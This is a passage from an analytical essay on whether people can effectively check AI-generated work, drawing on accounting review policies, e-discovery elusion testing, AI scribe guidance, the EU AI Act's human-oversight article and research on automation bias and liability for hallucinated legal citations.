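The sampling standards cover the client's records, so an auditor can't infer from them that she may spot-check her own AI-drafted memo. Some firms have stricter policies for such text. In Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*, Denny Ard of the accounting firm Forvis Mazars describes a rule that a person must compare AI output with the source material before using it to support an engagement. Reviewers must also confirm that the draft leaves out no important facts or exceptions. Ard says the firm doesn't tolerate skipping the review, but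 he leaves its extent to professional judgment, so it is unclear whether a reviewer has to check every figure.

At another firm, Armanino, a senior accountant has to tick a box at each step to confirm that she has reviewed the work before the software will continue, but the tick doesn't prove that she reviewed it. In the same article, the accountant Donny Shimamoto adds that the reviewer must be competent to judge the work, and compares an unqualified reviewer to a tax partner reviewing an audit.

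### Documents discarded in litigation

Before a trial, each side usually has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Large cases can involve millions of emails, so lawyers often use software to find the relevant ones. American courts have accepted this since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and English courts since *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016. The judges in *Ayinde* mention large disclosure exercises as a useful application of AI. A party has to make a reasonable search but isn't expected to find every relevant document.

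The software's mistakes include relevant documents that it discarded. To estimate how many there are, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents, which they call an elusion test. Suppose a company has a million documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers find that 80,000 of those are relevant. They then read a random 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1 percent. This suggests that the software missed about 9,000, so it found

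80,000/(80,000 + 9,000) = 90 percent

of the relevant documents. This share is called recall. The sample leaves some uncertainty, since the number of missed documents could plausibly be anywhere from 5,000 to 14,800, which puts recall between 84 and 94 percent.

A search can have an error rate of 1 percent among discarded documents and still miss most of the relevant ones. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant documents instead of 80,000, the same 9,000 misses would mean a recall of 10 percent. A lawyer who quotes the error rate without the recall hasn't shown that the search was adequate.

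The people who read the sample can make mistakes too. If they recognize only two thirds of the relevant documents, the 15 they found suggest that the software missed about 13,500. An elusion test can estimate how many documents the software missed, but it will rarely find the single email that decides the case. If one such email is among the 900,000, a sample of 1,500 has a 1 in 600 chance of including it. Courts accept this because having a team of lawyers read everything would be very expensive and would also miss relevant documents.

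### Clinical notes and public decisions

Medical regulators generally expect clinicians to check every AI-written note, but give them some freedom in how they do it. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, makes practitioners responsible for the accuracy and relevance of records from an AI scribe. In its 2025 guidance on scribes, NHS England likewise expects clinicians to review the output before relying on it. A doctor who signed nine notes unread because the tenth was fine would clearly fall short of these expectations, but reading all ten in full would probably be enough, even without checking them against a transcript.

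This means she checks every note, but possibly a much smaller share of the findings and doses in them. A clinic could also require her to compare every dose and allergy with the transcript, since errors in these can do the most harm.

The European Union's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

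Article 14 requires human oversight to match the risks and the context, so it doesn't generally require a person to check every output. It is much stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks matters because the nurses in Sydney rarely did their double-checks independently.

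None of this applies yet, because an amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI scribe is covered only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so a simple note-taking tool may never be covered.

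Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since knowing that a system can fail did not fully protect Skitka's students or Qazi's physicians. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the law for focusing on what the developer must make overseers aware of. How much people rely on a system also depends on its design and their working conditions, which the organization using it partly controls. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the act should refer to current research on the bias and hold both the developer and the organization accountable.

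### Do duties to check reduce errors?

The best-known argument that human oversight often fails is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the output instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

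Green wants to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review its justification. For an AI scribe, a hospital couldn't just write "a doctor reviews every note" in its safety plan. It would have to plant errors in some notes, count how many its doctors catch, and decide whether they catch enough.

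In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that lawmakers often add a person to a system without thinking about what she can do there. But they point out that, besides correcting errors, she might be there to explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, or take responsibility. An official who catches few errors may still be useful to a benefits claimant who wants to be heard. This is a good reason to keep people involved in public decisions, but it doesn't help a client whose brief contains a false citation.

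Another answer to Green is that blame can reduce errors, because people check more carefully when they expect to be penalised for mistakes. Skitka's experiment on accountability supports this. But the effect depends on how likely someone is to discover the mistake. Suppose a lawyer needs six minutes to look up a citation, 1 percent of her citations are false, and a sanction would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours. If opponents discover half of all invented cases, each lookup saves her an average of 30 minutes, well over the six it takes. If they discover only one misdescribed case in twenty, checking for misdescription saves her an average of three minutes, which is less time than it takes to read the case.

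Liability should therefore be best at preventing invented cases and worst at preventing misdescriptions, omissions and errors in notes that nobody else will read closely. The lawyer in this example also considers only her own losses, so she will still check too little if a misdescribed case would harm her client far more than it harms her.

Henderson reports that, according to Charlotin, court cases with hallucinated citations decreased worldwide in 2026. He attributes this to greater awareness and better AI models. Awareness presumably includes fear of sanctions, so the decrease is some evidence that blame makes lawyers more careful, but nobody has separated the effect of blame from the effect of better models.

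Who gets the blame also affects who has a reason to improve the checks. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a senior partner signed a brief with fabricated quotations, which he said a paralegal's citation check had missed. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In November 2026 the court sanctioned him personally and spared his firm, which had a clear AI policy. That seems fair if the partner ignored the policy. But if courts routinely spare firms that have one, a firm can protect itself by writing a good policy even if its lawyers don't have time to follow it. The *Ayinde* judges' warning to managing partners avoids this problem, as long as courts ask what the firm did as well as what it wrote down.

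Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's new rule to measure the effect of a duty to check. They could draw random samples of briefs filed before and after January 2027, in that court and in a federal appeals court without such a rule, and look up every citation. If the share of false citations fell by much more in the Tenth Circuit than in the other court, better AI models would be an unlikely explanation, because lawyers in both courts would be using them. Counting misdescribed cases separately would show whether lawyers had started reading the cases or were only confirming that they exist.
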